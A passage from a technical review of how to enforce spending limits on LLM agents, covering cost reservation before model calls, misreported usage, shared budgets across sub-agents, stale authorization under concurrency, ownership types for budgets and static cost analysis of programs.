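One low estimate doesn't necessarily put the agent over budget. In the worked example, a 10% error in the input count adds $0.006, while the unused output allowance leaves $0.105 of slack. The agent overspends only if it is already near its limit and the model writes almost as much as its cap allows.

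A provider can also raise its prices during a session, and the gateway then reserves too little until somebody updates its price list. The gateway has to reserve at the highest rate that could apply. It can't count on the discount for cached text, because a cache miss is charged at full price.

The second premise fails for some reasoning models, according to Khan, because their providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't limit. Whether the cap covers these tokens depends on how the provider defines it, so operators should check for each model they use. If the cap excludes them, a call with 1,000 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden ones would cost $0.375 at the illustrative prices, more than twice its $0.18 reservation.

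Where the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning tokens, the gateway can set that limit and reserve enough money to cover it. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about $0.015 to each reservation. (Khan gives ten times that amount for the same setting, apparently because of a unit error.) The gateway has to reserve for the full limit, although the model often uses less. Khan reports reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for models using extended thinking.

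The third premise has already failed in practice. Four reports about the agent framework Pydantic AI describe missing or incorrect usage data. To measure the possible effect, Khan simulated sessions with a $0.02 cap, using reservations and costs from 1,000 real calls. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, by up to 39.3%. When it reported a fifth of the true usage, every session exceeded the cap, by 137.9% on average. The library can't detect this because it has only the reported figures.

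Comparing the ledger with the provider's real billing data limits overspending. In another simulation where the provider reported only a fifth of the usage, a check after every three calls cut the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average overrun to 22.9%. An operator can do this only if the provider publishes billing data within seconds or minutes.

Usage reports can also go missing even when the provider counts correctly. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, the final token count comes at the end, so it may never arrive if the gateway cancels the stream. Cutting off a long answer to save money can therefore leave the gateway without a record of what the answer cost. The safe response is to charge the full reservation until the bill shows the actual amount.

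The operator can ensure that the fourth premise holds. If two calls check the balance before either reserves its money, both can reserve the same dollar. A lock or a database transaction prevents this and is essential once several agents share a budget.

### How much money a safe estimate ties up

Khan compared three ways of estimating a call's cost, using records of 5,190 calls.

| Method | Reservation as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
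|---|---|---|
| Static: count bytes and apply a fixed margin | 6.20 on average, 2.51 at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive: count bytes with an adjustable estimate | 2.11 at the median | Negligible |
| Direct: count the tokens with the model's tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

According to the paper's abstract, the static method reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. The median ratio is much lower because a minority of calls reserved far more than they used.

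Direct counting is the most accurate method, but it adds about 1.5 to 3 minutes over a run of 100 calls and makes only the input part of the estimate exact. In the worked example, the gateway has the right input count and still reserves 2.4 times the final cost, because the model writes far less than its cap. A ratio near 1.0 is possible only if the output costs little or nearly reaches its cap, or if the comparison excludes output. Operators whose agents write answers of unpredictable length probably won't match that ratio.

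Caching widens the gap between the reservation and the actual cost. If the 20,000 input tokens in the example come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the call costs $0.021, and the $0.18 reservation is almost nine times that. This will often happen with agents that resend a long history in every round.

A large reservation does no harm while plenty of budget remains, because the gateway releases the excess a few seconds later. Khan warns that on prepaid accounts, 1,000 sessions a day costing $0.50 each would commit $3,000 a day. That figure is the total of reservations made at different times, so the amount tied up at any moment should be much smaller.

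### Testing reservation on live models

Khan tested the Rust library with a retry loop, a common pattern in the catalogue of overruns. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and had a $0.02 cap. Five existing setups exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, and the library never did.

Three of the five setups (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited steps or turns instead of money, so their failure is weak evidence about spending limits. The other two, a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph and the LiteLLM gateway, tracked money but checked it after each call, so they allowed the call that exceeded the cap. The comparison with these two is more useful because it separates reserving money before a call from counting it afterwards.

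The 30 runs used the model's most predictable setting and were nearly identical, so they give little more than one observation per setup. Khan relies more on 160 runs with varied settings, in which the library allowed no overruns and wrongly refused no calls.

A four-line Python counter using the same estimator also kept a single agent within the cap in all 30 runs, so the protection came from reserving money before the call, not from the Rust library's extra checks on the programmer's code. Those checks matter only when agents pass parts of a budget to each other.

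Both the library and the Python counter were tested on short retry loops, and Khan measured spending from the usage providers reported. The results show that the arithmetic works when the premises hold, but not how often they hold over a week of mixed work.

### When nobody knows whether the call went through

Cancelling a stream leaves the price of the call uncertain. After a crash or a lost connection, it can be unclear whether the action happened at all, which is worse when the action is a payment.

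Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their tool calls, with a procedure for this. Before contacting an outside service, the runtime writes a record of the intended action, reserves the most it can use, and reserves any one-time permission it needs. It does all this in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave half of it done. Only then does it send the request. After a crash, the runtime uses the record to decide what to do:

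- If there is no record, the runtime never sent the request.
- If there is a record and the runtime can establish that the request never left, it releases the reservation and the permission.
- If the request may have left, it marks the outcome as unknown, charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and doesn't send the request again.

Under Zhang's rule, a runtime never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that nothing happened. Suppose an agent orders a $40 bank transfer to a supplier and the computer crashes before the bank replies. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, while assuming the transfer succeeded could leave the supplier unpaid. The runtime instead counts the $40 as spent and pauses the task until the bank or a person can confirm what happened.

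Agent libOS queries the outside service about an uncertain action only if the operator has installed a check to do so. These checks work better when each request carries an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The runtime can also restore an agent to an earlier saved state, but this doesn't reverse payments or emails already sent.

Charging the maximum can use up a budget without producing any answers. With the $0.18 reservations from the worked example, 27 lost connections in a row would exhaust a $5 budget. Releasing the reserved money would be riskier, because an agent on a bad connection could then run up charges that never appear in the ledger. For a hard limit, it is better to charge the maximum first and correct the total when the bill arrives.

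Agent libOS applies its procedure to calls, tokens, bytes and processor time, but not to money. If it retries a model call after a network error, it counts the attempts as one call, although a provider might bill for more than one. Zhang reports that the system passed all 33 tasks in its safety suite with no unauthorised effects. This result is evidence about the system's permissions but doesn't show how closely its counters would match an invoice.

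### Turning the remaining money into an output cap

Near the end of a budget, the gateway doesn't have to choose between a full-sized call and none. It can work backwards from the remaining money to the longest answer the agent can afford. If b is what remains and f is an amount held back for a final report, the cap becomes

q = ⌊(b − p_in·T − f)/p_out⌋

Suppose the agent in the worked example has $0.10 left. A call with a cap of 8,000 tokens needs $0.18, so the gateway would refuse it. But after paying $0.06 for the input, the agent can afford 2,666 output tokens, or 1,333 if it holds back $0.02.

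*MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles a small team of agents for each question. The system adds one agent at a time, choosing a model for each and measuring the actual cost before deciding on the next. It rules out any model that couldn't produce at least 256 tokens with the money left, and it stops if no model qualifies.

The system also counts the cost of reading an answer. If another agent still has to combine the team's results, it will read each output token as input. Xu and colleagues cautiously assume that one output token becomes four input tokens for the next reader. If the same model reads the answer, this raises the effective price of output from $15 to $27 per million tokens at the illustrative prices. The $0.04 left after paying for the input then buys 1,481 output tokens instead of 2,666. An agent working alone rereads its own output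 in every later round, so a gateway could make the same adjustment for it.

Xu and colleagues estimate one input token for every two bytes, about twice the usual count, and add a fixed allowance for formatting. They tested the system on 3,654 questions in reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Budget per question | Over budget | Final answer cut off | Stopped for lack of money | Correct answers |
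|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 or $0.004 | 0.02% | 16.93% | 12.70% | 56.06% |
| $0.005 | 0.01% | 7.71% | 5.74% | 61.42% |
| $0.05 | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 66.72% |

Overruns were extremely rare at every budget, but at the smallest budgets about one in six final answers was cut off and counted as wrong. These incomplete answers account for only part of the lost accuracy, since a smaller budget also means fewer agents and weaker models.

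The few overruns came from applying one byte-based rule to three models that split text into tokens differently. Xu and colleagues argue that counting with each model's own tokenizer would remove the overruns, and this is right as long as the provider honours the output cap. They calculated costs from token counts at fixed list prices, so the table doesn't show whether the totals would match a bill.

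### Overruns against needless refusals

Cautious reservations protect the budget, but they sometimes lead the gateway to refuse a call that the agent could have afforded. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 short tasks and a cap of $0.05. The gateway allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused 18. The allowed tasks averaged about $0.0018 each, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for five more. But reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104, which was slightly more than the agent had left.

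The effect is stronger with very small budgets. Khan describes an agent that made eight calls for $0.0054 under ordinary LangGraph and only two under the Rust library with the same cap. In another test at that cap, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the library blocked the first call in all 30 runs, so the agent did no work and never exceeded the cap.

If the agent makes one call at a time, the gateway refuses a call only when S + m > B, so the unspent amount B − S is less than m when that happens. With a reservation of $0.18, that is at most 3.6% of a $5 budget but could be 90% of a $0.20 budget. Over-reservation is therefore a serious problem mainly when the budget covers only a few calls.

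An operator who can tolerate a small overrun can reserve the typical cost instead of the maximum. In the worked example, reserving $0.075 for each call would leave less than $0.075 of the $5 budget unspent, but the final call could take the total up to $0.105 (2.1%) over budget. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a monthly bill but a poor one for a prepaid balance that can't go below zero, or for a payment limit that the operator has promised a customer never to exceed.

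A gateway can also reduce refusals without accepting overruns. It can use the fast byte count while plenty of budget remains, and run an exact token count, which takes a second or two, only when the byte count would lead to a refusal. It can set a low output cap for routine steps, such as choosing the next file to open, and a high one for writing the result. It can also offer the agent a shorter answer before refusing, though this works only for tasks where a short answer is still useful.

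## Budgets shared by several agents

An agent with a large task often delegates parts of it, along with part of its budget, to other agents. The spending limit then has to hold for the whole group. A parent agent might allocate more money to its sub-agents than it has, or two agents might spend the same dollar because each checks the balance before the other has paid.

### The conservation rule

Under the conservation rule, the budgets that a parent gives its sub-agents can never add up to more than its own. Take a parent with 100 units to spend on a report, where a unit could be a cent or a thousand tokens. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. The parent can divide the rest equally, let agents request amounts up to a maximum, or share it out by the expected difficulty of each job. With a weight w_j for each agent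 j, the last method gives

b_j = (B − reserve) · w_j/(w_1 + … + w_n)

If the parent keeps 10 units and uses weights of 4, 3 and 2, a researcher gets 40 units, an analyst 30 and a writer 20.

The researcher can delegate again under the same rule. Suppose it gives 15 of its 40 units to each of two search agents and keeps 10. One search agent uses 9 units and returns 6, while the other uses all 15. The researcher now has 16 units, uses 8 and returns 8 to the parent. Together, the researcher and its helpers have used 32 units.

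The table follows the parent's accounts through the whole job. For simplicity, the parent makes no calls of its own.

| Event | Free | Open grants | Settled use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent receives its budget | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| It funds the researcher, analyst and writer | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| The researcher finishes and returns 8 | 18 | 50 | 32 |
| The analyst asks for 12 more and gets them | 6 | 62 | 32 |
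| The analyst finishes, having used 41 of 42 | 7 | 20 | 73 |
| The writer finishes, having used 17 of 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Every row adds up to 100. In general, let b be an agent's budget, f its free units, g the units in open grants and s its settled use, which includes the use of finished sub-agents. Then

f + g + s = b

Spending x units moves x from f to s, and granting x units moves x from f to g. When a sub-agent finishes after using c of its x units, the parent subtracts x from g, adds c to s and returns x − c to f. None of these steps changes the sum f + s + g. If f never falls below zero and no sub-agent uses more than its grant, the group uses at most s + g, which is never more than b.

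The parent in the table granted 102 units in total without breaking the rule, because it had got 8 back before it granted the last 12. The rule therefore has to compare the budget with open grants plus settled use, not with the sum of all grants. Ye and Tan calculate the available pool as the reserve plus everything that finished agents returned. Their formula still gives 18 units after the analyst's top-up, although only 6 are left, so a program that uses it also has to subtract top-ups.

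The argument also assumes that every sub-agent stays within its grant, and careful division can't ensure that.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan place each budget inside a contract with seven parts. A coordinating agent can issue such a contract to each agent that works for it.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input the agent accepts | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
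| O | The format and minimum quality of the output | A list of issues, with at least 80% correctly identified |
| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | Running code, but not making payments |
| R | A budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 |
| T | The start time and maximum duration | One hour from activation |
| Φ | Weighted conditions for success | All items processed |
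| Ψ | Events that end the contract | A used-up budget, a cancellation or a fatal error |

A contract starts in the drafted state and becomes active once the resources are available. It then ends in one of four states: fulfilled if the total weight of the conditions it has met reaches a threshold, violated if a resource runs out, expired if time runs out, or terminated if someone cancels it. The definitions conflict when usage equals the limit. If the limit is 100,000 tokens, an agent that uses exactly 100,000 satisfies its budget but also triggers a violation, because both rules include the limit.

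A monitor outside the agent adds up the agent's use after each action and stops the agent once a budget runs out. Ye and Tan acknowledge that this can't prevent a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, but a program built on their library can refuse calls in advance. In a test by Khan with a $0.02 cap, the Agent Contracts setup allowed one call and refused the next before sending it. But in an earlier test, the library's wrapper had failed in every trial, and Khan had to enforce the cap with separate code.

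#### The 90% token saving

The paper's best-known result comes from pairs of agents that worked on 70 programming problems. In each pair, one agent wrote code, and the other tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. Each pair attempted every problem with and without a contract.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
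| Prompts show the budget | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 90% reduction can't be attributed to the token budget, because the contract also halved the maximum number of rounds and changed the prompts. The published figures also show that the token budget never stopped a run. Token use across the 70 runs under contract had a variance of 10.1 million, but a single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have been about 46,500 above the average, enough on its own to produce a variance of about 31 million.

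The average number of calls halved, and average tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to 770. Fewer rounds could explain part of the drop in tokens per call too, because later rounds resend a longer history. The prompts may also have made the agents write less. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributed.

The agents with a contract solved 37 of the 70 problems, and those without one solved 42. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out that the contract reduced the number solved.

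#### No violations, but an overrun

In another experiment, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer shared a budget of 100,000 tokens for each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule. Yet in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

Both statements can be true because they concern different sums. The paper defines conservation as a limit on use, but the experiment checked a limit on grants:

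- Use: c_1 + … + c_n ≤ B
- Grants: b_1 + … + b_n ≤ B

The coordinator can guarantee the limit on grants by adding the three grants before any agent starts. The limit on use follows only if each agent keeps c_j ≤ b_j, and one agent here did not. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the group would have used 116,000, and the experiment would still have counted no violation.

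If a monitor checks budgets only after each call, each agent can exceed its budget by up to the cost of its last call, so the group's possible overrun grows with the number of agents. Reserving each call's estimated maximum cost beforehand prevents this, as long as the estimate is high enough.

The first of the remaining two experiments used 24 crisis-communication tasks. Contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. The second used 50 logic puzzles. With a contract that allowed moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, 86% of answers were correct, compared with 70% for one that allowed no extended reasoning and 30 seconds. Timeout rates differed by the same 16 percentage points (10% and 26%), so the longer time limit alone may explain the gap.

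### Stale authorization

A group of agents can overspend even if the gateway checks every action in advance. Peng and Wu (2026) give a minimal example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. A team has a limit of 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit. The policy engine checks both requests before either transfer happens, calculates 9 + 1 = 10 each time, and approves both. After the transfers, the team has spent 11 credits.

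Peng and Wu call this failure stale authorization. Each approval was correct when the engine gave it, but the first transfer changed the total that justified the second approval. Ordinary database safeguards may not detect a conflict, because one transfer takes money from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. The transfers conflict only because both change the team total that the policy uses.

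The simplest remedy is a global lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the policy and act. But it also makes teams wait for each other even though their budgets are unrelated. A better system would let unrelated actions run at the same time and still never approve the eleventh credit. To design one, it helps to define exactly which outcomes are acceptable.

### Policy-state serializability

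Peng and Wu require policy-state serializability, which means that the outcome of simultaneous actions must match one that could have occurred if the agents had acted one at a time. The policy state is the set of stored facts that a policy reads, such as the team's spending so far.

More precisely, it must be possible to arrange all finished requests in a single sequence. Write S_i for the policy state just before request i, P for the policy and E for the effect of an allowed action. The sequence must satisfy

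decision_i = P(request_i, S_i)

S_(i+1) = E(S_i, request_i) if the decision is allow, and S_i if it is deny

The sequence must also produce the same effects and final state as the real run. If one request finished before another began, it must come before the other in the sequence.

The two transfers fail this test, so the outcome violates the condition. If Alice's transfer comes first, it raises the total from 9 to 10, so the policy would have to deny Bob's, but the system allowed it. The same contradiction arises if Bob's comes first.

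Peng and Wu prove that a system meets the condition if three premises hold:

- Policies are well typed and bounded, so they can't run arbitrary code or loop indefinitely.
- For every action, the tool's developer has declared all the policy state that its policy reads and that its effect reads or changes.
- If two actions share any declared state, the system runs them one after the other, reserves what each needs, or checks that nothing relevant has changed before it records a decision or carries out an action.

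The proof orders the requests by when the system carried out each allowed action or recorded each denial. If another action could have changed something that request i's policy read, the second premise implies that the two actions share some declared state. By the third premise, the system kept that state from changing unnoticed between the check and the point when it carried out request i's action or recorded its denial. The policy would therefore reach the same decision at request i's place in the order.

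The second premise is the easiest to break by accident. If the developer of a travel tool forgets to declare that bookings count towards the team budget, the system does not protect the budget while a booking goes through, and the problem of stale authorization returns without any error message. Declaring too much is safe but makes agents wait unnecessarily. The guarantee also requires complete mediation, so a script that edits the spending table directly can invalidate it.

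### Testing MasuGate

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate on the PostgreSQL database. MasuGate identifies the state an action depends on, locks that state, evaluates the policy, carries out the action and only then releases the lock. The agent receives the result of the action rather than a permission it could use later.

In the main test, agents made 256 simultaneous requests against a budget that had room for 50 transfers.

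| Method | Average transfers completed |
|---|---|
| Check, then act, with no coordination | 79.4 |
| Cedar, with spending supplied by the caller | 80.8 |
| Global lock | 50 |
| Policy written into a database transaction | 50 |
| MasuGate | 50 |

Cedar is a policy language with its own engine. Its result is due to how Peng and Wu connected it. The calling program gave the engine a spending total that could already be out of date. Any engine that returned a decision and left the caller to act on it later would have the same problem.

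The policy written into a database transaction was as accurate as MasuGate. Peng and Wu argue that MasuGate is easier to maintain because operators can change a policy without rewriting the code that moves the money. Five sample policy changes required editing 22 lines under either approach. With MasuGate, 18 of those lines were in the policy file and 4 were in trusted code.

A separate test measured speed, with 32 clients making transfers across 16 independent parts of the policy state. When the protected work took almost no time, the global lock was about 15% faster than MasuGate. When each transfer included 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for the global lock. Model calls take far longer than 10 milliseconds, so locking only the relevant budget should help much more when agents hold a lock during a call.

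Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department in which 256 workflows competed for budgets and stock. They compared MasuGate with two other governance tools, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. On average, Microsoft's toolkit completed 71.6 purchases, 59.0 of them valid; Omnigent completed 107.6, 66.2 of them valid; and MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid.

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily limit on agent costs, because its cost counter checks and charges in one indivisible step. It exceeded the team budget and the available stock, where the check and the purchase were separate steps. This suggests that the check and the charge need to be a single step, whichever product is used.

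The simulation used scripts instead of language models, and half the workflows competed for the same team and the same item. It shows how stale authorization happens, but not how often it would happen in a real company. Every request in these tests also included its price. For a model call, the gateway would have to use the call's maximum possible cost.

### Approvals that go out of date

Human approval makes the gap between the budget check and the action much longer. A manager may take an hour to approve a purchase that was within budget when the agent asked. If another agent spends the money in the meantime, the result is what Peng and Wu call a stale approval.

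Checking the policy again after the manager answers prevents the overspend, but the system may then reject a purchase the manager has just approved. Peng and Wu compared the alternatives by making one transfer wait one second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one that drew on the same budget tried to proceed.

| Method | Approved transfer succeeds | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer |
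|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a global lock | Yes | 0 of 16 | Waits |
| Check again after approval | No | 16 of 16 | Goes through first |
| Hold only the affected budget | Yes | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then fails |
| Reserve the amount | Yes | 16 of 16 | Fails immediately |

A reservation works best here because it holds only the money needed for the purchase, so other agents can still spend the rest of the budget. If the manager rejects the purchase, though, a competing agent that was refused the reserved money will have missed its own purchase needlessly, unless it tries again. A reservation should expire after a set time, because otherwise a manager who leaves on Friday without answering could tie up the money until Monday.

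Protecting approvals with reservations also slowed other work under heavy load. In a larger test with 64 teams and many waiting approvals, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within a second with reservations, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate only rechecked. But reservations preserved all the waiting approvals, while rechecking invalidated them all. Peng and Wu attribute much of the delay to the prototype's overhead.

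### Budget values that can't be copied

Locks and reservations work only if programmers remember to use them. Khan's Rust library can catch some of these mistakes before the program runs.

In most languages, a program can copy a number. If a parent agent stores its balance as the number 100, it can pass copies to two sub-agents, and each could try to spend 100 units. The library prevents this by making a budget an affine value, which the program can use at most once. Spending 10 units uses up the old budget and produces a new one of 90. Splitting that budget into 60 and 30 uses it up as well, so the parent can no longer spend from it. Sub-agents can return what is left, and the parent can merge it into its own budget.

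Rust's compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, checks this rule. It rejected three faulty programs that Khan wrote, one that gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one that copied a budget, and one that spent from a parent's budget after splitting it.

A stricter rule, called linear typing, would require the program to use each budget exactly once. Khan chose the looser rule because an agent that fails partway should be able to stop without extra code to dispose of its budget. Its unused units are then lost, which wastes budget but can't cause an overspend.

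#### The delegation test

Khan tested several versions of a program in which three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), except in the last version, and the program had to reserve 31 units before making it.

| Version | Parent's budget | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
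| Python with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a shared budget and a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked the balance, called the model and recorded the cost only after the reply. All three checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead.

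According to the paper's abstract, three disciplined alternatives never overspent, but its results list four. Most of these results are weak evidence that the alternatives prevent overspending. Splitting 60 units three ways left each sub-agent with 20, too little to reserve a single call, so none of them did anything. With 100 units, three calls costing 69 in total would have fitted even without a lock. The last version used a much shorter prompt that cost about one unit per call, so it couldn't have overspent either. Only Python with a lock did useful work under a budget too small for all three calls.

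The case for ownership types therefore rests on the three programs the compiler rejected, which show that a programmer who uses the library's budget type can't accidentally write the faulty Python version. A careful programmer can avoid the fault in Python too, but Python's compiler won't report a missing lock.

#### What the compiler leaves to the running program

The compiler ensures that two parts of the program can't hold the same budget, but it can't predict how much a model call will cost. The program itself has to subtract each reservation from the balance and reject any that exceeds it. If the cost estimate is too low or the provider misreports usage, the agent can still overspend without breaking any ownership rule.

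Some code also has to create the first budget, and any code allowed to do that can create more. Khan limits this permission to a short list of approved files, which a reviewer can check. The rule covers only code that uses the budget type, so a model call made through another library is not covered. It also applies only within a single running program. If a company runs copies of an agent on ten servers, the compiler can't stop each copy from starting with the full budget, and the servers need a shared database to track their combined use.

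Khan has not proved that the compiled program preserves every property of the source code, but no test found a violation. The other gaps are more likely to cause problems in practice.

### Splitting a budget or sharing a pool

The methods protect against different mistakes, so an operator may need more than one. The speeds in the table come from Peng and Wu's test with 10 milliseconds of work per transfer.

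| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock | Every decision uses current totals | All agents wait for one another; 53 transfers a second |
| Transaction on the relevant budgets | Every decision uses current totals, if developers have declared all shared state | Agents wait only for others that share a budget; 86 a second |
| Reservation | The same, and the money stays available during a long call or approval | Unused money stays tied up; about 64 a second |
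| Ownership types | No part of the program can copy or reuse a budget | Programmers have to use Rust or a similar language, and still need a check on amounts |

Reserving money in a short transaction is the best default for model calls, because the gateway holds the lock only for the few milliseconds it takes to reserve or settle the money. Holding the lock for the whole call could make other agents wait for minutes.

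The operator must also decide whether to give agents separate budgets or a common pool. Separate budgets guarantee each agent its share, but they can leave money in pieces too small to use, as the 60-unit Rust test showed. A pool avoids that waste but can be unfair. In another of Khan's tests, four agents shared a $0.05 pool on a first-come, first-served basis. Together they spent $0.04, within the cap, but one agent made 11 calls and another made only 2.

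A shared pool with a cap for each agent is often a good compromise. Three agents could share 100 units with a cap of 40 each, and the gateway would check both the agent's cap and the common total in the same transaction before every call. The caps add up to 120, so they would break the conservation rule if the operator treated them as grants. The group still can't spend more than 100, but the last agent to start may have only 20 units left.

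## Proving cost bounds before execution

Locks, reservations and caps enforce a limit while agents run. Before starting an agent, an operator may also want to know the most it could cost or whether its budget is enough for the task. These questions involve different claims, so researchers use different methods to answer them.

| Claim | What it has to hold for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded program: the program never uses more than B | Every run of the program by itself | Static resource analysis |
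| Enforced cap: a controller stops the program at B | Every run under the controller | Monitoring during the run |
| Affordable goal: some strategy reaches the goal using at most B | At least one way of choosing actions | Model checking, or planning with constrained decision processes |

An agent can overspend even when its goal is affordable, because it may choose an expensive strategy over a cheap one. A gateway can also enforce a $5 cap on a task that costs at least $8 to finish. Halting the agent at the cap therefore ensures only that spending stays within it, not that the task can be finished for that amount.

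### Paying for each step in advance

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. One kind, automatic amortized resource analysis, dates from 2003, when Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost used it to limit the memory that simple functional programs need. Hoffmann and Jost (2022), in *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis*, review the work since then. (Jan Hoffmann, the review's first author, is a different researcher from Martin Hofmann.)

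Take a program that adds up a list of invoices, where each invoice costs one unit of work. The analysis treats every item in the list as carrying q units of credit, called potential. A list of n items then holds

Φ = q·n

When the program takes an invoice off the list, it uses that invoice's q units for the step, and the units for the remaining invoices don't change. The q units are enough if q is at least 1. With q = 1, a list of three invoices starts with 3 units and has 2, 1 and 0 left after the first, second and third steps.

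In general, let Φ_i be the potential before step i and c_i the cost of that step. The analysis has to show that

Φ_i ≥ c_i + Φ_(i+1)

Adding up these inequalities cancels the potentials in between:

c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(n−1) ≤ Φ_0 − Φ_n ≤ Φ_0

Potential is never negative, so the total cost can't exceed the potential at the start. Unlike gas, potential exists only in the proof, and the running program doesn't keep a counter.

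The analyser finds q automatically by treating it as an unknown, collecting one inequality for each operation and giving them all to a standard solver. If the program goes through the list twice, the first pass has to leave p ≥ 1 units on each item for the second, so q ≥ 1 + p and the smallest solution is q = 2.

Comparing every invoice with every payment takes m·n steps for m invoices and n payments, which no linear formula can bound. *Multivariate amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann, Aehlig and Hofmann, 2011) extended the method to polynomial bounds that depend on several inputs. As *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) explains, the inequalities stay linear in the unknowns even when the bounds are polynomial, so the same solvers work.

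*Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) builds the budget into the programming language's type system, which calculates a cost bound and checks that it does not exceed the budget. The paper lists autonomous agents with time limits as one use.

The method suits an agent program that makes one model call for each document in a folder. If a call can cost at most $0.18, each document is assigned $0.18 of potential, and 30 documents cost at most $5.40. The method doesn't help with a loop that runs until the model outputs a stop signal, because the size of the input doesn't limit the number of rounds.

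### Gas limits that programmers can calculate

Smart contracts are a good test of static analysis because every instruction has a published gas cost. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) describes GASTAP, a tool that calculates an upper limit on the gas each public function of a contract can use.

GASTAP works on the compiled code, because the compiler sometimes adds loops that don't appear in the source. It first maps the jumps between blocks of instructions and works out how each block changes the sizes of the data. It then writes an equation for the gas each block uses and solves the equations together. If an instruction can use two different amounts of gas, GASTAP counts the larger one.

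One of the paper's examples is a lottery contract with a function that searches a list of n entries for the winner. Each turn of the loop costs at most 779 gas, so the cost C(i) from entry i onwards satisfies

C(i) = 779 + C(i+1)

until the list ends. With the fixed costs included, the function uses at most 1,570 + 779n gas. The ordinary Solidity compiler gave no finite limit for this function or for five others in the contract. GASTAP found instruction-cost formulas for all but one of the six.

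These formulas exposed a likely failure in the lottery contract. An outside service supplies the lottery's random number by calling the contract with a fixed 400,000 gas. GASTAP's formula for that call includes 229,380 gas plus 10,893 for each player, which comes to 392,775 with 15 players and 403,668 with 16. Albert and colleagues conclude that the contract should admit at most 15 players, because with more it could run out of gas and get stuck. But the calculation omits small charges for the length of the service's messages, and GASTAP found no formula for the call's memory gas. The 15-player limit is safe only if these charges fit within the remaining 7,225 gas.

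Price changes can also invalidate a proof. The winner search reads a stored entry on each turn, and since 2021 the first read of an entry has cost 2,100 gas. This is nearly three times the 779 gas that GASTAP allowed for the whole turn.

Albert and colleagues ran GASTAP on 258,541 public functions from real contracts. The table shows the results for instruction costs, which the tool calculates separately from memory costs.

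| Result | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 86.37% |
| Limit that depends on inputs or stored data | 5.48% |
| No answer within one minute | 5.08% |
| Finite cost, but no formula | 2.74% |
| No proof that the function stops | 0.28% |
| Control flow too complex | 0.05% |

GASTAP found a limit for 91.85% of the functions in the contract files it could decompile, but it couldn't decompile 19% of the files. If those files had as many functions on average as the others, GASTAP found a limit for about 74% of all functions.

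GASTAP found no formula for the lottery function that sells tickets. The function repeatedly subtracts the minimum bet from the player's payment, counting one ticket each time, until too little money is left for another. The contract sets the minimum bet to 0.01 ether when it is created, but the code stored on the blockchain doesn't include that instruction. GASTAP therefore could not rule out a minimum of zero, which would make the loop run forever. Once Albert and colleagues supplied the missing instruction and the fact that the amount is positive, the tool found a limit.

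*Gas Gauge* (2021) looks for loops whose length users can influence and suggests a maximum number of iterations that fits the available gas. An agent's developer can similarly limit how many documents or search results a loop may process.

### Proving that a goal is affordable

A limit on a program's cost doesn't show whether the budget is enough for the task. To determine that, a planner has to consider the actions available to the agent and how its environment could respond.

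Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can achieve over time, whatever everyone else does. Alechina and colleagues added resource limits to it in 2010, in a logic called RB-ATL. Its formulas look like this:

⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩ φ U ψ

The formula means that group A has a strategy, costing at most b, that keeps φ true until ψ becomes true. An operator could use

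⟨⟨agent^$5⟩⟩ (customer data intact) U (report sent)

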